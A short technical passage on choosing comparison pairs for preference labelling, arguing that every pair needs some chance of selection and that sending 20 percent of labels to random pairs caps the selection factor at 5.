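Every pair in the pool must have some chance of selection. Both best-and-worst selection and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule give all but one pair a probability of zero, and an optimal design can also exclude pairs. A developer can avoid this by choosing pairs at random for a fraction of the labels. If 20 percent of the labels go to random pairs, the selection factor never exceeds 5, though the response ratios can still be very large.
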